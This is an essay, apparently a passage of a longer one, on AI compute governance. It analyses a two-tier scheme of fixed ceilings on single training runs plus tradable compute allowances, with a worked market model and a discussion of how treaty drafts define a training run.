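# Fixed Ceilings on Single Training Runs Combined with Tradable Compute Allowances

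## Run limits, compute allowances and the case for using both

Many proposals to slow or steer the development of artificial intelligence limit computation. Training an AI system takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips and arithmetic more easily than talent or ideas. These limits can apply to the computation that goes into any single AI system, or to everyone's total use, with users allowed to trade their shares. A two-tier design combines both limits. Developers may buy and sell the right to compute, but no one may use more than a fixed amount to train a single system, however much they buy. The open question is whether such a design can keep the economic benefits of trading without concentrating the largest projects among a few developers.

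### Compute and training runs

The word "compute" can mean the hardware or the amount of calculation the hardware performs. Limits on training concern the amount, which is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed. A slow cluster running for a year can perform as much calculation as a fast one running for a month.

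A training run is the computation that produces or further trains one model. Where one run ends and the next begins is a difficult legal choice. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, the first run above $10^{26}$ FLOP produced Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The largest run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. By then, the compute used to train leading language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

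Regulators care about the size of a run because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, with occasional surprising leaps. The link is loose, since better algorithms can produce the same abilities from less compute, and some harmful systems need little of it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore recommend a compute threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A prohibition relies much more heavily on compute as a proxy for capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a prohibition based on compute. It states a preference for limiting training by what the trained system can do, but uses compute because that measure is available.

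A per-run ceiling is a fixed limit on the compute of any single training run, which no one can buy, sell or pool. An aggregate cap limits the total of everyone's covered compute in a period. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest site of late 2025 could complete more than twenty runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and expected one Microsoft site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A ceiling set at GPT-4's size would permit all of these runs. An aggregate cap would limit how many took place, but it would let a developer use the whole month's compute on a single model.

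The two limits also count very different quantities. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI attributes only about $500 million of that to the final training runs behind released models; the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. OpenAI also uses compute for inference, the computation a finished model performs when people use it. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, put this at around $10^{27}$ FLOP a year, based on 2.5 billion prompts a day at about $8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP each. By that rough estimate, OpenAI uses more compute to answer prompts in a year than went into any single training run on Epoch AI's mid-2026 list.

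It therefore matters whether the cap covers all compute or only training. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a laboratory's compute into serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, with reference shares of 45, 50 and 5 percent in his model. All three uses compete for the same chips, so under a cap on all compute, a developer could neglect its customers for a few months and put the freed compute into training without acquiring more allowances. A cap on training alone would prevent this, but inspectors would then have to distinguish training from other work. The basic two-tier design uses the broad cap and relies on the ceiling to limit the size of any single run, wherever its compute came from.

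### Trading under a fixed total

Under cap-and-trade, a regulator caps total compute and divides it into allowances, each a right to use one unit, which it gives away or auctions. Holders may then trade them, and anyone who uses more compute than their allowances cover pays a heavy penalty. The European Union has run a carbon market this way since 2005. An allowance is worth something only if the total is scarce. In the European market's early years, regulators issued too many permits and prices crashed, as Christoph recalls in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*.

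Letting holders trade allowances can increase the value produced by the same total of compute. Suppose one more unit of compute is worth $5 million to developer A, and the last unit in use at developer B is worth $2 million to B. If B sells A an allowance for one unit at any price between those values, both are better off and the total value produced rises by $3 million. Each further unit sold is worth a little less to A and a little more to B, so trading stops when the two values meet. The gain from trade is the total value added by these sales.

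Bornstein and Bedi write out the developer's side of this. (Their own scheme would cap inference and leave training alone, but the logic carries over.) Let $x$ be the compute a firm uses, $a$ its running cost per unit, $b$ the price of an allowance and $F$ the number of allowances it starts with. They assume that a model's errors shrink as $x^{-k}$, where $k$ is a positive constant, so the firm chooses $x$ to maximise

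$$-x^{-k} - ax + b(F - x).$$

The last term is income from selling spare allowances, or a bill for buying extra ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$k\,x^{-(k+1)} = a + b.$$

The firm keeps computing until the benefit of one more unit equals its running cost plus the allowance price, $b$. With $k = 1$ and $a = 1$, for instance, raising $b$ from 0 to 3 halves the firm's use. All firms face the same $b$, so they all value their last unit equally, net of running costs. Under a fixed total, $b$ settles where their combined use equals the cap.

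$F$ has dropped out, so in this model a firm that receives more free allowances gets richer but uses no more compute. Negotiators can therefore bargain over the initial shares without making the result less efficient. This depends on the firm taking the price as given, which is doubtful in a market with a handful of very large buyers.

Tradable allowances suit carbon because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it, so a regulator who has fixed the total can ignore who ends up with the allowances. Compute may be different, and Christoph, who proposes tradable permits for large training runs, concedes that "compute is not harm". One run of $10^{27}$ FLOP needs as many allowances as a hundred runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but it may yield a model with dangerous abilities that none of the hundred middling models has. Trade can also make the larger run more likely, because a developer who expects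 more profit from it than others expect from their smaller projects will outbid them.

It is unclear how much worse a single giant run would be than the same compute spread over smaller runs. In Gan's model, the pace of progress depends on the total compute a laboratory gives to capability research, raised to a power between zero and one, and not on the size of any one run. If that is roughly right, many medium-sized runs and experiments advance the frontier nearly as well as one huge run, and the aggregate cap provides most of the restraint on progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats run size as a fair proxy for danger now but unlikely to be one in the long term, since further training and heavy use of existing models can add danger without a new giant run. These are reasons to have a cap as well as a ceiling, and to doubt that any ceiling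 can stay at one number for long.

### The rule and its two tests

Write $C$ for the aggregate cap and $R$ for the per-run ceiling. Developer $i$ ends the trading period with $h_i$ allowances, and all holdings together come to at most $C$. Its training runs use $r_{i1}, r_{i2}, \dots$ and everything else it does uses $o_i$. The developer complies if

$$\sum_j r_{ij} + o_i \le h_i \quad \text{and} \quad r_{ij} \le R \ \text{ for every run } j.$$

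In words: it needs enough allowances for all its compute, and no run may exceed the ceiling. Take $R = 10^{26}$ FLOP purely as an illustration. A developer with $10^{27}$ FLOP of allowances could carry out ten runs at the ceiling, with nothing left for customers. If it buys as much again, it could carry out twenty. It still could not carry out one run of $2 \times 10^{26}$. (The formula supposes that each run starts and finishes within the period. For a run that straddles two periods, the ceiling has to apply to the whole run, or a developer could train the same model up to $R$ every January.)

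An allowance in this sense is a right to use compute during a period. Some schemes instead ration the right to build computing hardware. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) discusses one from "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues. In it, countries cap their production of computing hardware and robots, sell building permits to the highest bidder and let companies trade them. In terms of the car, a building permit limits how many engines are built, while a use allowance limits how far anyone drives. Chips last for years, so even with a limit on new ones, the existing stock can run at full capacity, on one model or on fifty.

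Building permits and use allowances would also be held by different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which is equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The deal would not have changed a registry of building permits, but under use allowances Anthropic would have needed enough to cover whatever it ran there. The drawback of use allowances is that somebody has to meter the work, whereas new chips come from very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider that supply chain concentrated enough for inspectors to track every new AI chip.

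No published proposal appears to set out the whole two-tier design, though its parts have been proposed separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a fixed limit on training runs, and *The Closing Window* (2026) examines a regime built on the same idea. Christoph proposes an aggregate cap and tradable permits but no ceiling on individual runs, and Bornstein and Bedi do not propose such a ceiling either. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement measures in eight proposed agreements. They list caps on chip production in two of the eight but do not list tradable allowances. The absence of allowances is weak evidence, because their subject was verification and they might have passed over a trading scheme. Nobody has tried the combination on AI, so any judgement of it must rely on reasoning about the parts and on other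 fields that have combined similar rules.

### Four things that can concentrate

"Concentration" is ambiguous here because four separate things can become concentrated, and a rule that limits concentration in one may do nothing about the others.

| What may concentrate | What it would look like | What acts on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest run | One run of $10^{27}$ FLOP in place of ten runs of $10^{26}$ | Per-run ceiling |
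| Number of frontier-scale runs | Most compute goes into runs at or near the ceiling | Aggregate cap, as an upper bound only |
| Who conducts those runs | One developer trains nearly all the largest models | Limit on what one developer may use |
| Who holds allowances | A few firms or states own most of the supply | Limit on ownership; trading ratio |

The ceiling directly limits only the size of the largest run. Lowering it can even allow more frontier-scale runs (those at or near the largest size the rules permit). With a cap $C$ and a ceiling $R$, at most $C/R$ runs can reach the ceiling, so a cap of $10^{28}$ FLOP and a ceiling of $10^{26}$ FLOP allow at most a hundred. If negotiators halve the ceiling and leave the cap alone, the maximum rises to two hundred, though the runs are smaller. Neither test prevents a single developer from conducting them all.

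Compute use is already uneven. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory at just under a million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) at about 0.6 million. The top two account for a little over half of the five laboratories' total. But the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so a market in allowances would open with many potential sellers outside the leading laboratories, though those sellers might not remain after several years of trading.

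A state might also own a large stock of allowances and conduct no training runs. A holder big enough to move the price could withhold allowances to raise its rivals' costs, and the result in which $F$ drops out would then fail.

The obvious remedy is a holding limit, a maximum on the allowances that one holder may own or use. If no developer may use more than 20 percent of the cap, at least five developers are needed to use the full cap, but they need not all conduct frontier-scale runs. With the same cap of $10^{28}$ and ceiling of $10^{26}$, a fifth of the cap is enough for twenty runs at the ceiling. If the other four developers use their shares to serve customers, one developer could conduct every frontier-scale run while complying with the cap, the ceiling and the holding limit. To prevent this, a regulator would need to limit each developer's frontier-scale runs.

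A gentler instrument, borrowed from pollution control, is a trading ratio, the number of allowances a buyer must acquire for each unit it may use. At a ratio of 1.5, a large developer that wants to use another $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP has to buy $9 \times 10^{26}$, and the regulator cancels the difference. This is equivalent to a transfer discount of one third. Christoph's permits use a similar multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits a developer needs according to independent evaluations of its safeguards. To work against concentration, the ratio would have to rise with the buyer's existing holdings, with small buyers trading one for one.

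The ratio raises the large buyer's effective price for an extra unit from $b$ to $1.5b$. It will still buy when the unit is worth more than that, so the ratio slows accumulation without stopping it, and may barely affect a well-funded developer. The drawback is that when a unit is worth between $b$ and $1.5b$ to the large buyer, the trade no longer happens and the compute stays with someone who values it less. Cancellation also shrinks the total compute that everyone may use, which a regulator might welcome as extra caution or offset by issuing more allowances at the start.

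## A worked market: four developers, one cap and one ceiling

A small invented market shows how much of the value of trading remains when buying allowances cannot raise the ceiling on a run. The numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and do not estimate what compute is worth to real developers.

The regulator caps total compute at 50 units and grants 12.5 allowances to each of four developers. For now, each developer has one model it could train. A run of size $x$ is worth $v\sqrt{x}$ to its developer, where $v$ is 6 for Developer 1, 3 for Developer 2, 2 for Developer 3 and 1 for Developer 4. Returns diminish, since quadrupling the compute only doubles the value. Running costs are zero, all compute goes into training, and every developer takes the allowance price as given.

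If the developers cannot trade, each trains with its own 12.5 units. The square root of 12.5 is about 3.54 and the four values of $v$ add up to 12, so total value is about 42.4.

### Free trade

At that starting point the developers value an extra unit very differently. The value of one more unit is the derivative of $v\sqrt{x}$, which is $v/(2\sqrt{x})$. That comes to 0.85 for Developer 1 and 0.14 for Developer 4. Trade closes the gap until all four value their last unit at the market price $p$:

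$$\frac{v_i}{2\sqrt{x_i}} = p \quad \text{for every developer } i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_i = \frac{v_i^2}{4p^2}.$$

The four runs must add up to 50. The squares of 6, 3, 2 and 1 also add up to 50, so $4p^2 = 1$ and the price is 0.50. The runs are 36, 9, 4 and 1 units, and their total value is $36 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 50$. Trade has raised the total value by 7.6, or 18 percent.

The same condition underlies pollution markets. John Dales first suggested tradable permits in 1968, according to *Efficiency without Optimality*, a history of pollution pricing. W. David Montgomery then showed in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972) that a market in permits meets a pollution target at the lowest total cost, because each firm cuts emissions until its cost of cutting one more unit equals the permit price.

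The invented developers differ far more than the real ones do. Developer 1's run is 36 times the size of Developer 4's, while among the five laboratories that Epoch AI tracks, the largest user of compute at the end of 2025 had 2.8 times as much as the smallest. Working backwards from those figures with the same square-root rule gives a value of $v$ for each laboratory. With those values, trade from an equal start adds only about 1.5 percent. The calculation assumes all five already pay the same price for compute, which is doubtful, but it is still a reason not to take the 18 percent seriously as a forecast. The gap between laboratories could widen, though. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing a third faster than the rest of the world and go from 20 percent of global AI compute to about 80 percent within five years.

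### A ceiling of 16

Now the regulator forbids any run above 16 units. Developer 1 has to stop at 16, which leaves 34 units for the others. Developer 2 would take 21.9 of those in the free-trade proportions of 9 to 4 to 1, so it also has to stop at 16. Developers 3 and 4 divide the last 18 units 4 to 1.

| | No trade | Free trade | Trade with a ceiling of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1's run ($v = 6$) | 12.5 | 36 | 16 |
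| Developer 2's run ($v = 3$) | 12.5 | 9 | 16 |
| Developer 3's run ($v = 2$) | 12.5 | 4 | 14.4 |
| Developer 4's run ($v = 1$) | 12.5 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Allowance price | none | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Total value | 42.4 | 50 | 45.5 |
| Sellers' revenue | 0 | 11.75 | 2.35 |

Trade now adds 3.1 instead of 7.6, so about 40 percent of the gains remain. That share is sensitive to the level of the ceiling. With a ceiling of 29 units, 93 percent of the gains would remain, and with 20 units, 65 percent would. At 12.5 units none would, because every developer would be back at the initial grant.

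The ceiling changes the condition for the developers it restricts. They would still like to buy at the market price, but they may not use what they buy. With $\mu_i$ for the gap,

$$\frac{v_i}{2\sqrt{x_i}} = p + \mu_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is zero for any developer whose run is below the ceiling. This gap is the ceiling's shadow price, the amount a developer would pay, on top of the price of an allowance, for permission to make its run one unit larger. At 16 units Developer 1 values another unit at 0.75, so its shadow price is $0.75 - 0.26 = 0.49$. Developer 2 values another unit at 0.375, which gives 0.11.

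Nobody pays the shadow price, but it is a fair measure of the incentive to evade the ceiling. Developer 1 could gain nearly twice the allowance price for every unit it used above the ceiling without being caught, for example by persuading an inspector that one long run was two. A developer at the ceiling also has a stronger reason to look for better algorithms, because it gains more from an idea that makes its 16 units go further.

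Developers below the ceiling, by contrast, have less reason to economise on compute because allowances are cheap. A related worry arose in climate negotiations over international trading, where some governments wanted to limit how much of its national target a country could meet by buying permits. The Third Assessment Report from Working Group III of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, explains that they worried countries would put off innovation and changes to their own infrastructure if permits were too cheap.

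### Why the price falls, and who loses

The price falls from 0.50 to 0.26 because the ceiling reduces demand without changing supply. Developer 1 bought 23.5 allowances under free trade, but under the ceiling it can use only 3.5 more than its grant. The price drops until other developers, who value allowances less, are willing to use the remaining 20.

The closest published analysis is *Supplementarity* (2000), which examines proposed limits on permit purchases under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Ellerman and Sue Wing prove that a binding limit on any country's purchases lowers the permit price if the other countries take the price as given and face rising costs of cutting emissions. Buyers that the limit does not restrict then buy more, which makes the price fall less but does not reverse the fall. Sellers lose, and most of their loss goes to the buyers as cheaper permits.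 In effect, the buyers become a cartel that acts as a single dominant buyer, or monopsony, even though they have not colluded.

The same transfer appears in the four-developer market. Each developer's position is the value of its run, plus what it earns from selling allowances or minus what it pays for them. Moving from free trade to the ceiling lowers Developer 1's position from 24.3 to 23.1 and Developer 3's from 8.3 to 7.1. Developer 4's position falls from 6.8 to 4.2, more than half of the total loss. Developer 2's position rises slightly, from 10.8 to 11.1, even though the ceiling restricts it, because it now buys allowances at a low price instead of selling them.

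A looser ceiling would even favour Developer 1. At any level between about 20 and 36 units, it saves more on the allowances it still buys than it loses in the value of the compute it gives up. Its best level is about 29, which is also where it would stop without a ceiling if it took its own effect on the price into account. The largest developer's support for a generous ceiling would therefore be poor evidence that the ceiling makes it worse off. Ellerman and Sue Wing found the same pattern in their simulations of the Kyoto market. The United States would have complied more cheaply under a wide range of explicit limits than under free trade, although its negotiating group opposed such limits.

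The ceiling cuts sellers' revenue by four fifths. Under free trade, Developers 2, 3 and 4 sell 23.5 allowances at 0.50, for a total of 11.75. Under the ceiling, only Developer 4 sells, and its 8.9 allowances at 0.26 bring in about 2.35. This matters most for states with no leading developer, which might join an agreement in order to receive allowances and sell them. A grant of 12.5 allowances is worth 6.25 under free trade but 3.3 under the ceiling. In their scheme for inference, Bornstein and Bedi present allowance sales as a new source of revenue for up-and-coming companies. A run ceiling would reduce that revenue if it limited the main use for which large developers bought allowances.

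A regulator could compensate the sellers with larger grants without changing the runs in this model. But the money would have to come from another developer's grant, and Developer 1 has already lost the run it wanted.

A tight enough ceiling would eliminate the market by driving the price of allowances to zero. With one run each and a ceiling of 12, the four developers could use only 48 of the 50 allowances, leaving two that nobody could use. Ellerman and Sue Wing describe the same effect in emissions trading. Russia and its neighbours held surplus permits, known as "hot air", because their emissions were already below their targets. Once the restricted demand for permits fell below that surplus, the price collapsed to a token sum.

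### A second run for the largest developer

The analogy with Kyoto is inexact because a purchase limit stops a country from buying more permits for any reason, while a run ceiling only stops a developer from using them all in one run. This difference has not shown up so far because each developer in the model has only one project.

Real developers use compute for much besides final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) extended Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI to Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market. Final training runs took about 10 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax.

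Suppose Developer 1 can train a second model, worth half as much as the first at any given size ($v = 3$). The benchmarks must be recalculated, because the second model adds value even without trade. If nobody trades, Developer 1 uses 10 of its 12.5 units on the first model and 2.5 on the second, and total value is 44.9. Under free trade without a ceiling, total value is 54.3, the price is 0.54 and Developer 1 uses 76 percent of all allowances.

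The ceiling limits Developer 1's first run to 16 units. The remaining 34 units go to four other runs: 13.3 to Developer 1's second run, 13.3 to Developer 2, 5.9 to Developer 3 and 1.5 to Developer 4. The price is 0.41 and total value is 52.0. About 75 percent of the gains from trade remain, compared with 40 percent when each developer has one run. But Developer 1 now holds 59 percent of the allowances, up from 32 percent when it had only one run.

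The second project in this calculation could be a training run, customer service or a programme of small experiments. The figures would be the same in each case because the project uses less than 16 units.

Better second projects push both numbers up together:

| Developer 1's projects | Gains from trade that survive the ceiling | Its share of allowances with the ceiling | Its share without the ceiling |
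|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 40% | 32% | 72% |
| A second, worth half as much | 75% | 59% | 76% |
| A second, worth as much | 88% | 64% | 84% |
| Three, all worth as much | 100% | 89% | 89% |

In the last row, the ceiling has no effect because Developer 1 would choose three runs of 14.8 units anyway. Every run complies, all of the gains remain, and a single developer holds nearly nine tenths of the allowances.

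In these cases, the market regains efficiency largely because allowances become concentrated again. Developer 1 has the most valuable uses for compute, and the gains from trade come mostly from moving allowances to it. When the ceiling leads Developer 1 to use its purchases for a second run, it keeps buying allowances, and the market recovers most of those gains.

A holding limit shows how much of the recovery depends on this. In the case with a second run worth half as much, 72 percent of the gains survive a limit of 50 percent of the cap, hardly fewer than the 75 percent without it. At 40 percent the figure is 58, and at 32 percent, the share Developer 1 had with only one run, it is 36. The first few points of deconcentration are cheap because the last units Developer 1 buys are worth little more to it than to anyone else. Each further cut costs more than the one before. (A trading ratio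 would tax those purchases where a holding limit forbids them, and Alaska's halibut fishery has real measurements of what limits on holders cost.)

Sellers also gain when Developer 1 makes a second run. Their revenue under the ceiling rises to 7.2, three times what it was when each developer made one run, because the biggest buyer is back in the market. A holding limit of 40 percent would lower the price from 0.41 to 0.30. States that joined in order to sell would therefore have good reason to side with the largest developer against any holding limit, and such a limit may be hard to add later if the agreement relies on those states for support.

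### Lowering the ceiling

At most $C/R$ runs can reach the ceiling, so lowering the ceiling while the cap stays fixed makes room for more of them. With a cap of 50, a ceiling of 16 leaves room for three and a ceiling of 10 leaves room for five. The actual number depends on what developers want to do. In the market where Developer 1 has a second run worth half as much, one run is at the ceiling when the ceiling is 16. At 12.5, three are, two of them Developer 1's. At 10, all five runs in the market are at the ceiling, which is the maximum possible. Developer 1's share falls to 40 percent, and only 27 percent of the gains from trade remain.

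Whether the extra runs are a problem depends on what the ceiling is meant to prevent. If a run of 10 units is harmless, five of them are no worse than one. But if the danger comes from the number of developers with a system near the frontier, or from the number of chances for something to go wrong, a lower ceiling may increase it. A regulator who wants smaller frontier-scale runs without permitting more of them has to lower the cap in the same proportion as the ceiling.

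### If value rises faster than the square root

The square-root relation between a run's size and its value is a convenient guess, so the table repeats the calculation for other relations. The ceiling stays at 16, and Developer 1's second run, where it has one, is still worth half as much as its first.

| Value of a run of size $x$ | Gains that survive, one run each | Gains that survive, second run for Developer 1 | Developer 1's share, with a second run |
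|---|---|---|---|
| $v \ln x$ | 63% | 95% | 55% |
| $v\sqrt{x}$ | 40% | 75% | 59% |
| $v x^{0.75}$ | 28% | 53% | 63% |
| $v x$ | 19% | 31% | 64% |

The market loses more value under a ceiling when a large run is worth more relative to several smaller ones. The bottom row has no diminishing returns, and Developer 1 would end up with all 50 units under free trade.

Measurements of capability give some support to the upper rows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rise roughly with the logarithm of training compute. By the estimate it uses, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points. How value grows with compute also depends on how much each point is worth. If each point adds the same amount of value, the top row applies. If each point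 raises value by about 8 percent, value grows with the square root of compute, and at about 17 percent it grows in proportion to compute.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, but that the social and economic value of a steady rise in intelligence is "super-exponential". If he is right about value, even the bottom row of the table may understate the value lost to a ceiling.

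The one direct experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), found much steeper diminishing returns. Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks and assigned most participants one of thirteen language models. A tenfold increase in the model's training compute was associated with a 6.3 percent reduction in task time. In terms of output per hour, that is an exponent of about 0.03, far below the 0.5 of a square root, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

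Merali's tasks took about 25 minutes, and participants used a chat window with limited tools. Graders' marks rose by half a point on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute when the models did the tasks alone, but did not rise when people used the models. Participants with the best models tended to make the output worse. A market where AI systems work mostly on their own could therefore reward large runs much more than this experiment suggests.

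By contrast, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's computing capacity grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025 and its annualised revenue grew tenfold, which is close to proportional. But these figures cover total compute, including whatever serves customers, over two years in which the algorithms also improved and millions of people discovered the product. They suggest that a large developer would pay well for more allowances, but they do not show that it would lose much by spreading them over several runs.

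In every row, the model counts whatever a developer would pay as value. If part of what Developer 1 earns from a bigger run comes from taking customers from Developer 2, their combined gain is smaller than the market price suggests, and so is the loss from a ceiling.

### If runs have a minimum useful size

Some projects may be worth nothing until they reach a certain scale. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) contains a hint of this in computer vision. It finds diminishing returns to scaling data, compute and model size together in most of the small and medium-sized systems it analyses. The exception is the hardest task, sorting images into a thousand classes, where returns increase at the smallest scale and diminish by the medium one. Small vision systems are weak evidence about frontier-scale runs, but the effect is easy to add to the market model.

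With one run each and the square root restored, a low threshold changes little. If a run below 5 units is worthless, the best free-trade allocation drops Developer 4's run and raises Developer 3's to 5 units. About 43 percent of the gains remain under the ceiling, compared with 40 percent without the threshold.

Trade matters far more when the minimum run size falls between the initial grant and the ceiling. If runs need at least 15 units, no developer can train on its grant of 12.5, so the market's whole value comes from pooling allowances. Under the ceiling, three developers train at 16 units each, Developer 4 trains nothing, and two allowances go unused, but 93 percent of the gains remain.

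The ceiling can eliminate most of the gains from trade when a project needs more compute than it allows. If Developer 1's project needs at least 20 units, it cannot go ahead. The other three developers can use only 48 allowances between them, the price falls to zero, and only 10 percent of the gains from trade remain. A regulator who set the ceiling to prevent that project would see this loss as the rule working as intended.

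### If the ceiling stays fixed while the cap grows

The important quantity in this model is the ratio of the ceiling to the cap. If both double, every run doubles and every percentage stays the same. If only the cap grows, the ceiling becomes more restrictive each year without a vote to tighten it.

With one run each, four developers under a ceiling of 16 can use at most 64 allowances. Once the cap reaches 64, each developer's grant covers the largest run it is allowed, so there is nothing to trade and the price is zero. A cap of 64 is only 28 percent above the original. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and a cap growing at that pace would pass 64 in under three months. If Developer 1 has a second run, the price stays above zero until the cap reaches 80. At a cap of 75, however, the price has already fallen from 0.41 to 0.15, and the share of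 the gains that survives has halved to 37 percent. If developers can keep finding worthwhile new projects, the price takes longer to fall, but the number of runs at the ceiling grows with the cap.

A fixed ceiling allows more capable runs as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year (other estimates are faster). After one year at that rate, a 16-unit run can do what took 48 units at the start, which is more than the 36-unit run the ceiling originally prevented. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to cut the ceiling from 16 units to about 5.3. With the cap still at 50, the maximum number of ceiling-size runs would then rise from three to nine.

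## Fixed limits on a training run, and what counts as one run

In the four-developer market, everybody agreed on the size of a run. Negotiators would have to choose a ceiling without knowing how much compute is dangerous, and define which computation counts towards it. One detailed attempt to do both is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, drafted in November 2025.

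### A ceiling without a market

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Developers could carry out smaller runs freely. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a similar ban in a 2023 draft treaty. They called it a "global compute cap", but it limited the compute used for each system rather than the total used by everyone.

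MIRI's ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP is far below the frontier. A run of that size costs about a million dollars, and Grok 4 took roughly 500 times as much compute. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system. It compares this uncertainty to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It argues that a limit on capability itself would come too late, because developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be impossible to contain.

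The ceiling also has to remain low enough until the agreement takes effect, which the team imagined would take one or two years. If better algorithms keep cutting compute needs to a third each year (MIRI suspects that the recent rate is much faster), a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP two years after drafting would match one of $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP at the time of drafting. DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier Chinese model, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so a ceiling set at a quarter of that figure could allow models stronger than DeepSeek-R1 by the time it applied.

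One reason to set the ceiling higher is that larger runs are easier to monitor, since 100,000 chips are much harder to hide than 1,000. MIRI gave this little weight. It calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. But the same chips would pass $10^{22}$, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in about a week, and would reach $10^{23}$, the draft's separate limit on further training of a finished model, in under eleven weeks. The limit on unmonitored chips therefore protects the ceiling much better than it protects the lower thresholds, and MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably find clusters of 16 chips.

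The draft has no tradable allowances, so a developer could not buy its way above the ceiling, but it could ask for an exception. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a version of the treaty text on the website of a book by two MIRI researchers, lets a two-thirds majority of the agreement's Executive Council authorise larger runs under supervision, for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. MIRI envisages a council of only the United States and China at first, so both would have to agree. In a two-tier design, these votes would be worth a great deal of money, and a developer with plenty of allowances it could not otherwise use would have a strong incentive to describe its next large model as medical technology to get an exception.

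### What goes into a model

The ceiling is only as effective as its definition of a run, because a finished model results from many computations, some done months earlier or inside other models.

The largest part of training is usually pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers may later resume pretraining with new data, which is called continued training. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that both OpenAI and Anthropic do this, and that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is the earlier Fable 5.0 trained for longer. If he is right, a rule that treats every release as a new run would count only the training that Fable 5.2 received after Fable 5.0.

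Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on narrower material, such as legal documents. A single round rarely uses much compute, but thousands of companies fine-tune models that somebody else built, so the rule has to specify when a modified model becomes a new one and who is responsible for it.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, and on the chips it looks much like the computation used to answer customers. A definition of training that covered only the adjustments would leave out the computation spent on attempts.

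Developers also use existing models to generate synthetic training data for new ones, which takes compute before the new model's training starts. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", which raises the question of whether the teacher's training should also count toward the student's total. Suppose training the teacher took $10^{26}$ FLOP, generating its outputs took $10^{25}$ and training the student took $5 \times 10^{25}$. The student's total is $6 \times 10^{25}$ without the teacher's training and $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ with it.

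If the teacher's training compute counts towards the student's total, no one can distil a model that is already at the ceiling, even to make a cheaper and weaker version of it. This rule also could not be applied strictly, because text from older models is all over the internet. If the teacher's compute does not count, the student inherits much of what the teacher learned and still has $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP left for reinforcement learning, after which it can teach the next student. A workable compromise is to count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs and to require separate approval when a developer deliberately trains on the outputs of a model near the ceiling.

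### One model in three stages

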